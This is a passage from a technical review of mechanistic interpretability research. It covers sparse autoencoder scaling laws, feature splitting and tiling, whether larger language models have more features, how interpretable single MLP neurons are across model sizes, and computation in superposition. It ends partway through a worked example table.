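Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of TopK dictionaries on GPT-4. Here $n$ is the number of latents, $k$ is the number that the SAE keeps active on each token, and $L$ is the squared error divided by the error of always guessing the average vector:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k).$$

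The Greek letters are fitted constants. Putting in their values and collecting the powers gives

$$L(n,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The first term is the error that a larger dictionary can remove. It falls as a power of $n$, and $\gamma$ makes the power steeper when more latents are active. With one active latent the exponent is only 0.017, so enlarging the dictionary hardly helps, but the exponent is 0.16 with 32 active latents and 0.22 with 128. In any dictionary with more than about 500 latents, activating more of them reduces this term, because the steeper power of $n$ outweighs the factor $k^{0.26}$.

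The second term is a floor that doesn't depend on $n$ at all, and $\eta$ makes it fall slowly as $k$ rises. Gao and colleagues did not initially expect a floor, but including one made the fits much better. They suggest that some of the activation may be unstructured noise, or structure of another kind. The formula gives these errors:

| Active latents | 131,072 latents | 1 million latents | 16 million latents | Floor |
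|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

With 32 active latents, doubling the dictionary size removes about 11% of the error above the floor, so halving that error takes a dictionary about 70 times as large. The formula applies only when $k$ is small compared with the layer's width, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that width.

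A larger dictionary can have lower error without finding more of the model's features because, as Gao and colleagues point out, it has a looser information bottleneck. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 430 bits in a dictionary of 131,072 latents and about 650 bits in one of 16 million, so the larger dictionary can describe each vector in more detail regardless of what its latents represent. An infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct each vector with a single active latent and reveal nothing about the vector's structure.

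### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues then held $k$ at 32 and compared models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. They also had a worse exponent, meaning that the error fell more slowly as latents were added. As a result, the difference in the number of latents that small and large models needed grew at lower target errors.

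This is the most direct evidence that larger models have more features, but there are other explanations. If a larger model represents more features, many of them rare, a dictionary of a given size would leave out more of them. The error would also fall more slowly as the dictionary grows, because there would be a longer tail of rare features to add.

The larger model might instead have more features active at once. Suppose a small model has 40 active features on a typical token and a large one has 80. With only 32 active latents, the dictionary has to merge features into latents for common combinations, and it needs many more of these latents for the large model. The formula for GPT-4 fits this explanation too, since lowering $k$ from 32 to 16 worsens the exponent from 0.16 to 0.13. Keeping $k$ fixed while the number of active features doubles could have a similar effect, even if the total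 number of features stayed the same. In the toy model of *Emergent phases of superposition*, more active features also require more width, so a wider model could plausibly have more of them.

A wider stream may also be harder to reconstruct because it has more dimensions. If part of the activation is noise spread evenly over all $m$ dimensions, the best match among $n$ random directions captures about $2\ln n/m$ of the noise's variance. For a million directions, that is 2.8% at a width of 1,000 and 0.7% at a width of 4,000. The wider model would then have a higher error at the same $n$ and $k$, even with the same features.

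Varying $k$ separately for each model would help distinguish these explanations. If a larger $k$ brought the large model's curve back to the small model's, the number of active features would be the likely cause. Because the published comparison uses a single $k$, it shows only that larger models are harder to describe sparsely, and having more features is one possible reason.

### When new latents cover old features

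The error can also keep falling while the dictionary gains hardly any new features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models SAE training as dividing $n$ latents among features, with feature $i$ getting $n_i$ of them. The best division has the lowest total loss.

If every feature is either on or off, one latent is enough to reconstruct it, so the loss is lowest when $n$ latents represent the $n$ most common features, one each. Each additional latent then represents a new feature. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, as it does with width under weak superposition. Adding features from most to least common matches the order in which the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries acquired concepts.

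Curved features, such as the circle of months, are different because an SAE can split them among several latents, which Michaud and colleagues call tiling. When they trained SAEs with more latents on points around a circle, each latent covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until it levelled off after dozens of latents.

To see what tiling does to a whole dictionary, suppose that $n_i$ latents reduce the loss on feature $i$ to $n_i^{-\beta}$. Multiplying by the feature's frequency $p_i$ and adding up gives the total loss, $\sum_i p_i n_i^{-\beta}$. At the best division, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, so $p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ must be the same for every feature. Therefore

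$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the exponent's magnitude is below 1, so the latents spread over a long tail of features and the number of features found grows in proportion to $n$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the allocation falls so steeply that the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary gets. The number of features found then grows only as $n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of features found by a factor of about 5.4.

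A single curved feature can take up most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was curved, with $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, and all the others were either on or off. A dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features, and nearly all the remaining latents represented the curved one.

The loss follows a power law in both cases, with an exponent equal to the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The exponent of 0.16 for GPT-4 could therefore come from a long tail of rare features or from the tiling of common ones. Similarly, the worse exponents in larger GPT-4-style models could reflect a longer tail of rare features or curved features that are harder to tile.

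Michaud and colleagues leave open which case real dictionaries are in. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) measured how often latents are active in three dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. The frequencies fell roughly as a power of rank with an exponent between 1.0 and 1.2, which suggests that $\alpha$ is between 0 and 0.2. Tiling would then dominate only if $\beta$ were even lower. If one latent at a time covers a patch of a $D$-dimensional surface, the distance between neighbouring patches shrinks as $n_i^{-1/D}$ and the squared error as $n_i^{-2/D}$. This makes $\beta = 2/D$, which is below 0.2 only if the surface has more than ten dimensions. On this estimate, a large dictionary would waste some latents on a circle of months, but not most of them.

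The estimate is rough because tiling splits one common feature across many less common latents, so latent frequencies may not match feature frequencies. The frequencies of the rarest latents also fell more steeply than a power law, which would make tiling more likely. But when Michaud and colleagues let the points on their toy shapes vary in distance from the origin, the loss levelled off early and the SAEs didn't tile the shape. If real features vary in strength in this way, tiling may be a minor problem.

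### Do feature counts level off?

If a dictionary is finding features that belong to the model, the count should stop rising once the dictionary is large enough. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on small networks, using a count that gives little weight to rarely used latents. Let $p_i$ be latent $i$'s share of the total activation across all latents and inputs. The effective number of features is

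$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the shares. Dividing $F$ by the width of the layer gives their measure of superposition. Four latents with equal shares count as four features. If one has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, the count is about 2.6.

Splitting a latent still raises the count when the count is based on entropy. If the latent with 70% splits into seven latents with 10% each, the count rises from 2.6 to 10, although the network being measured hasn't changed.

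The test used multi-task sparse parity. In this task, some input bits select one of three subtasks, and the network has to determine whether the number of ones among that subtask's four bits is odd. The task limits how many meaningful features there can be. Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on it, then trained dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents on the networks' activations. With a sparsity penalty of at least 0.1, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising over the whole range, which they attribute to splitting. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely.

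The feature count can level off, but whether it does depends on the penalty the researcher chooses. The known structure of the parity task helps show which penalties are reasonable, but we have no equivalent guide for language models. There, a strong penalty might stop the count from rising just by keeping rare features out of the dictionary.

The entropy count can also level off while a dictionary is still finding features. In one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active at least occasionally, but Bereska and colleagues report only 5,600 effective features. Adding a million rare latents that together had 0.1% of the activation would raise that count by only about 1%. So the entropy count is a reasonable measure of how many features account for most of a layer's activity, but not of how many features the layer has in total.

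Bereska and colleagues warn that the absolute numbers change with the SAE's settings, and recommend comparing networks only under identical settings. It isn't obvious what counts as identical for models of different widths. Giving both models the same number of latents could leave too few for the wider one, while giving both the same number per dimension automatically gives the wider one a larger dictionary.

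### Which latents recur in larger dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found that many latents persist as dictionaries grow. If splitting replaced all the latents in each larger dictionary, any count of features would be arbitrary. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. Between 26% and 59% also recurred in dictionaries trained on different data, compared with at most 15%, and usually none, of the directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance.

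One theory is that representations consist of a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. Under idealised assumptions, this set is unique in the strong sense that any smaller dictionary that still describes every vector exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries at once. A model would then have a definite number of features.

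The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting should return in a large enough dictionary, alongside the narrower ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. At every level, recovery was best in one of the two largest dictionaries, and some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes and then returned. But the theory requires a suitable sparsity setting, and the tests used embedding models, which may differ from models that predict the next token. The results are consistent with atomic features existing, but they don't prove that they do or show how many there are.

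### Which features small and large models share

Comparisons between models of different sizes need a baseline, because models of the same size also differ. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four shared the same latents. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did, and most latents were active about equally often in all the models. This shows that models of similar size can share a dictionary, but separately trained SAEs might not have the same latents, because the shared training rewarded agreement between the models.

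*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) compared separately trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It paired latents that were active on the same text, then measured how well the two sets of directions lined up. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, the best pair of middle layers scored 0.73, early layers scored about 0.35, and random pairings scored below 0.04. Scores on a stricter test, which compared the distances between latents, never exceeded 0.22, so even well-matched latents had rather different neighbours in the two models.

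A more direct method is to translate one model's activations into the other's. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained linear maps (with an offset) between the residual streams of small and large models in the same family. They ran the first half of GPT-2 small, mapped the result into GPT-2 medium and ran the larger model's later layers on it. The loss was 3.08, about the same as the small model's 3.07 and well above the larger model's 2.77.

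They also mapped the larger model's stream down to the smaller width and back up again. This raised GPT-2 medium's loss only from 2.77 to 2.81, but Gemma-2-9B's from 2.36 to 2.66. The round trip doesn't use the small model's layers, so it tests only whether the information fits into fewer dimensions. For GPT-2 medium, nearly everything that affects the average prediction fits. Rare features could still be lost, because they contribute little to the average loss.

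Chen and colleagues then tested which latents from GPT-2 small carried over to GPT-2 medium. They rewrote sentences to keep the structure but change the meaning, and classified a latent as structural if it stayed active across the rewrites. Structural latents, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. The others, which they called semantic, tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use most of their new dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while basic language processing stays similar. In the Gemma models, directions for steering the model into another language transferred better for common languages than for rare ones, which supports this a little.

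These comparisons are better evidence of which features models share than of which ones are new in larger models. Pairing latents leaves out those without a match, and transferring a small model's dictionary can only show which of its latents carry over. When Chen and colleagues transferred a dictionary from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, up to 42% of the variance remained unexplained, which could come from new features, finer versions of old ones, or a poor transfer. Larger models plausibly split concepts more finely, but the clear examples of splitting, such as the eleven San Francisco latents, come from enlarging the dictionary of a single model.

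The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries allow a better-controlled comparison because their numbers of latents, sparsity levels and relative depths match across all five models. A researcher could use them to check whether the latents in larger models that have no match in smaller ones represent new concepts or finer versions of concepts the smaller models also represent.

### Features per dimension

A rough estimate for Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that its residual stream represents many more features than it has dimensions. Anthropic hasn't published the stream's width, but if it were as large as 20,000, the 12 million live latents would amount to 600 per dimension. Even if feature splitting had inflated the count tenfold, there would still be 60 per dimension, and the dictionary was missing many rare concepts. Superposition in the residual stream therefore seems to persist at the scale of a 2024 production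 model.

The trend with size is much less certain. The residual stream is four times wider in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-0.6B, so the number of features would have to quadruple to keep the ratio of features to dimensions constant. If features grew in proportion to parameter count, the ratio would more than triple, and if both models had the same number of features, it would fall to a quarter. The number of features probably grows, since larger models recall more rare facts and need larger dictionaries. But a model can represent a fact without giving it a new direction, by storing it in the weights or combining existing features. No measurement so far can establish whether the number of features grows faster than width.

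Common and rare features may also follow different trends. If larger models mostly share the common features of smaller ones and add rare ones, each common feature could have more room in the wider residual stream even as the number of features per dimension rose. An entropy-based ratio would then fall with model size, while a plain count per dimension would rise.

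## Do single neurons become easier to read as models grow?

A researcher chooses the number of latents in a dictionary, but the architecture fixes the number of MLP neurons. If each neuron had one recognisable function, researchers could study a model neuron by neuron without training a dictionary first. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, however, the median neuron scored 0 for interpretability. That model had only 512 neurons, and a larger one might have enough to give each common feature its own.

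### Sparse probing in Pythia

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, compared seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They collected labelled examples of more than 100 features, such as whether a passage is in French, whether a token is a verb, or what a named person does for a living. For each feature and layer, they trained a linear classifier on 256 MLP neurons, kept the neurons with the largest weights, retrained, and repeated this until one neuron was left. If one neuron predicts a feature about as well as 256 do, the feature has something close to a dedicated neuron.

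In the early layers, features were spread over several polysemantic neurons. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to two-word phrases such as "social security", but not to either word paired with a different one. Many neurons met this criterion almost perfectly, but on a much larger sample of text they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three of them still separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because the three had few other phrases in common. This arrangement suits two-word phrases well because only one can end at any given token. The separation shows that a later layer could read the phrase from these neurons, but it doesn't show that any layer does.

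The weights gave some supporting evidence. In toy models, large input weights together with strongly negative offsets are a sign of superposition. In the language models, this pattern was much stronger in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest.

In the middle layers, some features seemed to have their own neuron. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model was active on the word "return" only in Go code. Other neurons responded to French text. Ablating one of them hardly affected other text, but it raised the loss on French by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and by 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons, so a neuron in a large model can be just as easy to label but explain much less of what the model does.

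### Dedicated, split and unchanged features

On average, larger Pythia models concentrated a feature in fewer neurons, but the trend varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a single neuron as the models grew, while this changed little for parts of speech and compound words. The smallest models had the most concentrated representations of some of the simplest properties of text.

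Gurnee and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that larger models learn more rare features, as in the quantization model described earlier. Even small models represent parts of speech, so growth makes little difference to those features, while facts about people get their own neurons only in larger models. The other cause is splitting. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalized for emphasis online. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons in the large model, even though each neuron is more specific.

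A feature that needs several neurons isn't necessarily in superposition. A probe for athletes may combine a neuron for each sport. Researchers can test for this by checking how many of those neurons are active at once, since only one should be active for each athlete. But a probe for living female footballers might combine neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. All three would be active together, as they would be in superposition, even though each has a clear meaning of its own.

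The comparison also used the best neurons from the best layer. The largest model has far more neurons to choose from, so its best match for a feature would probably be closer even if its typical neuron were no easier to read. The results are therefore better evidence about whether large models have some neurons that are easy to read than about whether most of their neurons are.

### One concept with offshoots

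Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons in modern networks have one main job. Cammarata had helped find the InceptionV1 circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons, but now considers that interpretation an error because no later neuron uses the combination. To Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the structure needed to show such spreading.

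Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to the architecture. After changes designed to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, even though the network's size and training data stayed the same. This is strong evidence that something other than size can determine whether neurons are readable, at least in vision models.

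Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has neurons for specific kinds. On this account, neurons become more specific as models grow, but not easier to read. This fits the splitting in Pythia but differs from the toy models, where a shortage of dimensions makes unrelated features share them.

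For language models, Cammarata counts each sign of a neuron's activation separately and calls it a pole. Many recent models use a design called SwiGLU, in which a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input $h$ and multiplies them:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h).$$

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the neuron is nearly off when the gate reading $g \cdot h$ is strongly negative. When $g \cdot h$ is positive, $a$ has the same sign as $u \cdot h$. The neuron adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its fixed output vector, so positive and negative activations change the stream in opposite directions.

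In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign, so a neuron whose two signs have different jobs counts as two poles with one job each. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 3.3 million poles, so 2–4% is about 66,000 to 131,000 poles. These may not matter for understanding typical behaviour, but they matter to anyone who wants a complete list of what the model represents.

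### Related or unrelated?

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and treats the later meanings as offshoots of the first, but someone who had not watched the neuron during training might well see "iy" and "do it yourself" as unrelated.

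Cammarata thinks the exact percentage matters less than why features share a neuron. If a network groups features merely because they rarely interfere, many other groupings would have worked almost as well, and a researcher who knows one of a neuron's features can infer little about the rest. But if the features developed from one another, a researcher can trace the connection between them.

But a neuron having related functions doesn't rule out superposition. The networks of Prieto and colleagues were in superposition, and they gave overlapping directions to related words such as "December" and "Christmas". Cammarata's examples are better evidence against arbitrary sharing than against sharing in general.

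The results also depend on how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, nearly 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even neurons closely tied to one concept respond to others, but that each concept tends to produce activations in its own range, with little overlap. Two studies of the same neuron could therefore both be right if one found a single concept in the strongest activations and the other found several by looking at all of them.

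The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can also be unrepresentative. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that responds to "prime factors" and many other phrases. Yet 16 of its top 20 examples, from 10 billion tokens, came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", which makes the neuron look more specific than it is.

In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. We can't attribute the jump to 90% to larger models alone, because the architectures, the tools and the definition of a neuron's job also changed.

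### Testing neurons by ablation

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In one test, they ablated the least active 92.2% of neurons on each token in the experts the model had selected, and the loss rose by 2.9%.

They call this effect modest. A 2.9% rise in GPT-2 medium's loss of 2.77 would be about 0.08, roughly a quarter of the gap between its loss and GPT-2 small's. The weak activations are individually unimportant, but together they may account for a good part of a larger model's improvement over a smaller one.

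Sparse activity also doesn't show that each neuron represents only one feature. Suppose a layer with 4,096 neurons represents 100,000 features, each spread over three neurons. The average neuron then takes part in 73 features. If 100 features are active at once, they use at most 300 neurons, or 7.3% of the layer. Ablating the other 92.7% would do no harm, even though the neurons are highly polysemantic.

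### Counting the roles of a neuron

More direct evidence comes from neurons' roles in circuits. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation in different contexts and which later neurons use its output. They grouped similar patterns into what they call modes. Two passages belong to the same mode if the neuron takes part in much the same computation on both, even if the passages look unrelated.

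Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of their causal effect. One neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. The number of modes also depends on how similar two patterns must be to fall into one group, so it isn't an absolute count of concepts.

They then used AI agents to experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. A second model used each description to decide whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy test. A neuron that responds only to tornadoes could be described as "weather" and still pass, because few random passages mention the weather. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar problem with a neuron for the titles of research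 papers. It scored above 0.95 out of 1 on their labelled examples, but in ordinary text less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings.

A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Tigges and colleagues ablated the neuron, substituted the predicted values and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The predictions repaired 73% of the recoverable damage, but only where activations were strong. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions do more than summarise examples already seen, but it again tests only the strongest responses and could miss a separate concept that activates the neuron more weakly.

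Tigges and colleagues defend this focus by arguing that neurons have most of their influence at the extremes, above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. That is a good reason to start there, but a safety researcher may care about a rare role that has little effect on the average loss. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) similarly objects that the value of the descriptions depends on whether they still work on unusual text, and suggests testing them on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

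### What a neuron writes

Most studies label a neuron by the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at neurons' outputs instead. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics have little in common, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John". An automated description of the inputs that activate it didn't mention the name.

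Shone and Dunlap used a method called the J-lens to interpret what neurons write to the residual stream. Elie describes the basic calculation in *J-space, open models*. A researcher nudges the residual stream at one layer, records how the final layer changes, and averages this over many positions and prompts. Multiplying the result by the model's output matrix shows which tokens a direction tends to promote. The method therefore accounts for what later layers typically do with the direction.

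Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't measure how many neurons respond to unrelated things, so it is consistent with studies that find many such neurons. The John neuron, for example, responds to two unrelated kinds of input, which makes it polysemantic by the definition Gurnee and colleagues use, but it contributes a single concept.

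A neuron's outputs help explain what it does for the model, but they don't remove every ambiguity. Someone who saw only that the John neuron was active could not tell whether the text was about passwords or the Bible. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using both their inputs and their outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer models worked about as well as trained methods.

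Facts were also spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, but these neurons mostly represented related concepts. A single neuron can therefore be readable without containing the fact itself.

### A smaller share but a larger number

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) extended the ablation test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which run all their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

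In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed on each token still rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
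| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These totals add up the neurons in every layer, so a deeper model can need more neurons even if each layer needs the same number. inneratom-ai found that added layers explained most of the rise between two mixture-of-experts models in the Granite family. Dividing the totals for two of the dense families by the number of layers, and then by the width of the stream, gives a rough idea of how much depth and width matter there:

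| Model | Layers | Stream width | Neurons kept per layer | Kept per stream dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 18 | 640 | 780 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 4,600 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 1,024 | 1,100 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 5,120 | 4,700 | 0.9 |

Larger models have more layers, which raises the number of neurons used on each token by a factor of about 3.4 in Gemma 3 and 1.4 in Qwen3. The number used within a layer also rises, about sixfold in Gemma 3 and fourfold in Qwen3, but the residual stream widens slightly faster. Each layer of a larger model therefore uses more neurons on each token, but not more per dimension of the residual stream.

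The rise in neurons per layer is consistent with the idea that larger models need larger dictionaries because they have more features active at once. It doesn't measure $k$, though, because a feature may use several neurons and a neuron may contribute to several features. The budget is also slightly stricter for large models, since 2.9% of a lower loss is a smaller absolute amount.

For a researcher who wants to explain a single prediction, the total number of neurons matters more than the share that are easy to read. Reading 286,000 neurons is harder than reading 14,000, even if each has a better description. But many of them probably do similar things on most tokens, and a given behaviour may depend on only a few. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, which makes it more plausible to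 trace circuits through neurons.

### Experts and the router

Mixture-of-experts models complicate the comparison because a router decides which experts process each token. If an expert receives mostly words for food, a neuron inside it may seem to respond only to "apple", even if the neuron would also respond to "tornado" if the router sent that word to the expert.

inneratom-ai found that neurons in experts looked unusually selective, with their strongest activations on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two models, the study then grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent cleanness came from sorting the tokens. A neuron that never receives "tornado" is still easier to interpret in practice, but the result says little about whether neurons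 in dense models become cleaner.

The study didn't include this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model Tigges and colleagues used. The effect may be weaker in that model because its routing depends much less on which token is being processed.

The published sparsity figure for that model also leaves out the shared expert, which runs on every token alongside the experts that the router selects. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched and kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, or 7.8%. With the shared expert included, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss budget. Its activity is still sparse, but less so than the published figure suggests.

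### A crowded stream with uncrowded neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a typical well-trained transformer to compress features in its residual stream, using directions that are almost at right angles, but not in its MLP neurons. This view fits much of the evidence above. It applies to models near their full capacity, because a model with room to spare doesn't need to compress features anywhere.

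Part of the argument is that the stream has much more need for compression, since the neurons of every layer write to it. Another part is that if features already overlap in the stream, each neuron's input is somewhat noisy, and letting features share neurons too would add more noise. A network could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but Linsefors thinks this probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

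Linsefors also points to Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters*, which splits a model's weights into small subcomponents (a later section covers the method). The paper found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than neurons, which suggests that the layers may not need to compute more separate things than they have neurons. Like a count of latents, this number may depend partly on the method.

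Even without superposition, a layer can distinguish more things than it has neurons by combining neurons, as in the example of the living female footballer. Thirty such neurons have 4,060 combinations of three. So the number of concepts a person can name doesn't show how many features have to share neurons.

### Which claims conflict

Linsefors's position is compatible with the evidence of superposition from SAEs on the residual stream. The 12 million live latents in Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that many features share the stream, but they don't show whether each of the model's neurons has a single function. Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, features can still interfere with each other in the stream and in the weights.

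Researchers disagree about how polysemantic single neurons are. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* starts from the view that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on context, and *NeuronScope* (2026) also treats many neurons as polysemantic. Linsefors and Cammarata think this is mostly untrue of well-trained modern transformers. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions, since the John neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs but not if judged by its output. Some may come from the models studied, because the older evidence relies heavily on small ones, including the one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues.

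The mixed responses of neurons in Pythia's early layers are harder to explain. A neuron that responds to "prime factors" and to many unrelated phrases could have a single output that suits all of them, as the John neuron does, or later layers might have to combine its output with those of other neurons. Gurnee and colleagues measured what activates these neurons. Tracing how later layers use the neurons' outputs would be a direct way to decide between the two possibilities.

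Recent work also hasn't settled whether size itself makes neurons easier to read. Cammarata's 300-fold comparison used vision models, Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions on one language model, and the study of 23 models measured how many neurons matter, not how many functions each one has. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% claim by labelling neurons. Applying the same labelling rules to the smallest and largest models of one family, including weak activations, would separate the effect of size from the effects of changes in architecture and tools since 2023.

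## How much can a layer compute with features that share neurons?

If features did not share neurons, a layer could compute at most one new feature per neuron. Sharing raises that limit, but a layer can still compute far fewer features than it can store. This is because a stored feature needs only a direction that later layers can read, while a computed feature also needs some of the layer's limited number of weights to determine which inputs it depends on.

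Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to output the absolute value of each of many sparse features, an early example that Shi and colleagues review. Separate circuits would need two ReLU neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. The network had fewer neurons than features, so several neurons jointly computed each output. When a feature wrongly raised an unrelated output, another neuron pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU removed the error.

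### Computing every AND with shared neurons

The AND of two features is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. If the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are themselves either 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute it as

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

A set of $d$ features has $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, so computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features in this way takes 499,500 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) calls this task the universal AND and shows how to do it with far fewer neurons.

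In this construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it activates whenever any two or more features in its subset are present. To find the AND of a particular pair, a readout averages the activations of all the neurons whose subsets contain both features.

Suppose that three neurons read both "French" and "law". Neuron 1 also reads "dog", neuron 2 "poetry" and neuron 3 "bird". The readout for "French and law" then gives these averages:

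| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Average | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, law | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| French, dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| French, law, dog | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |

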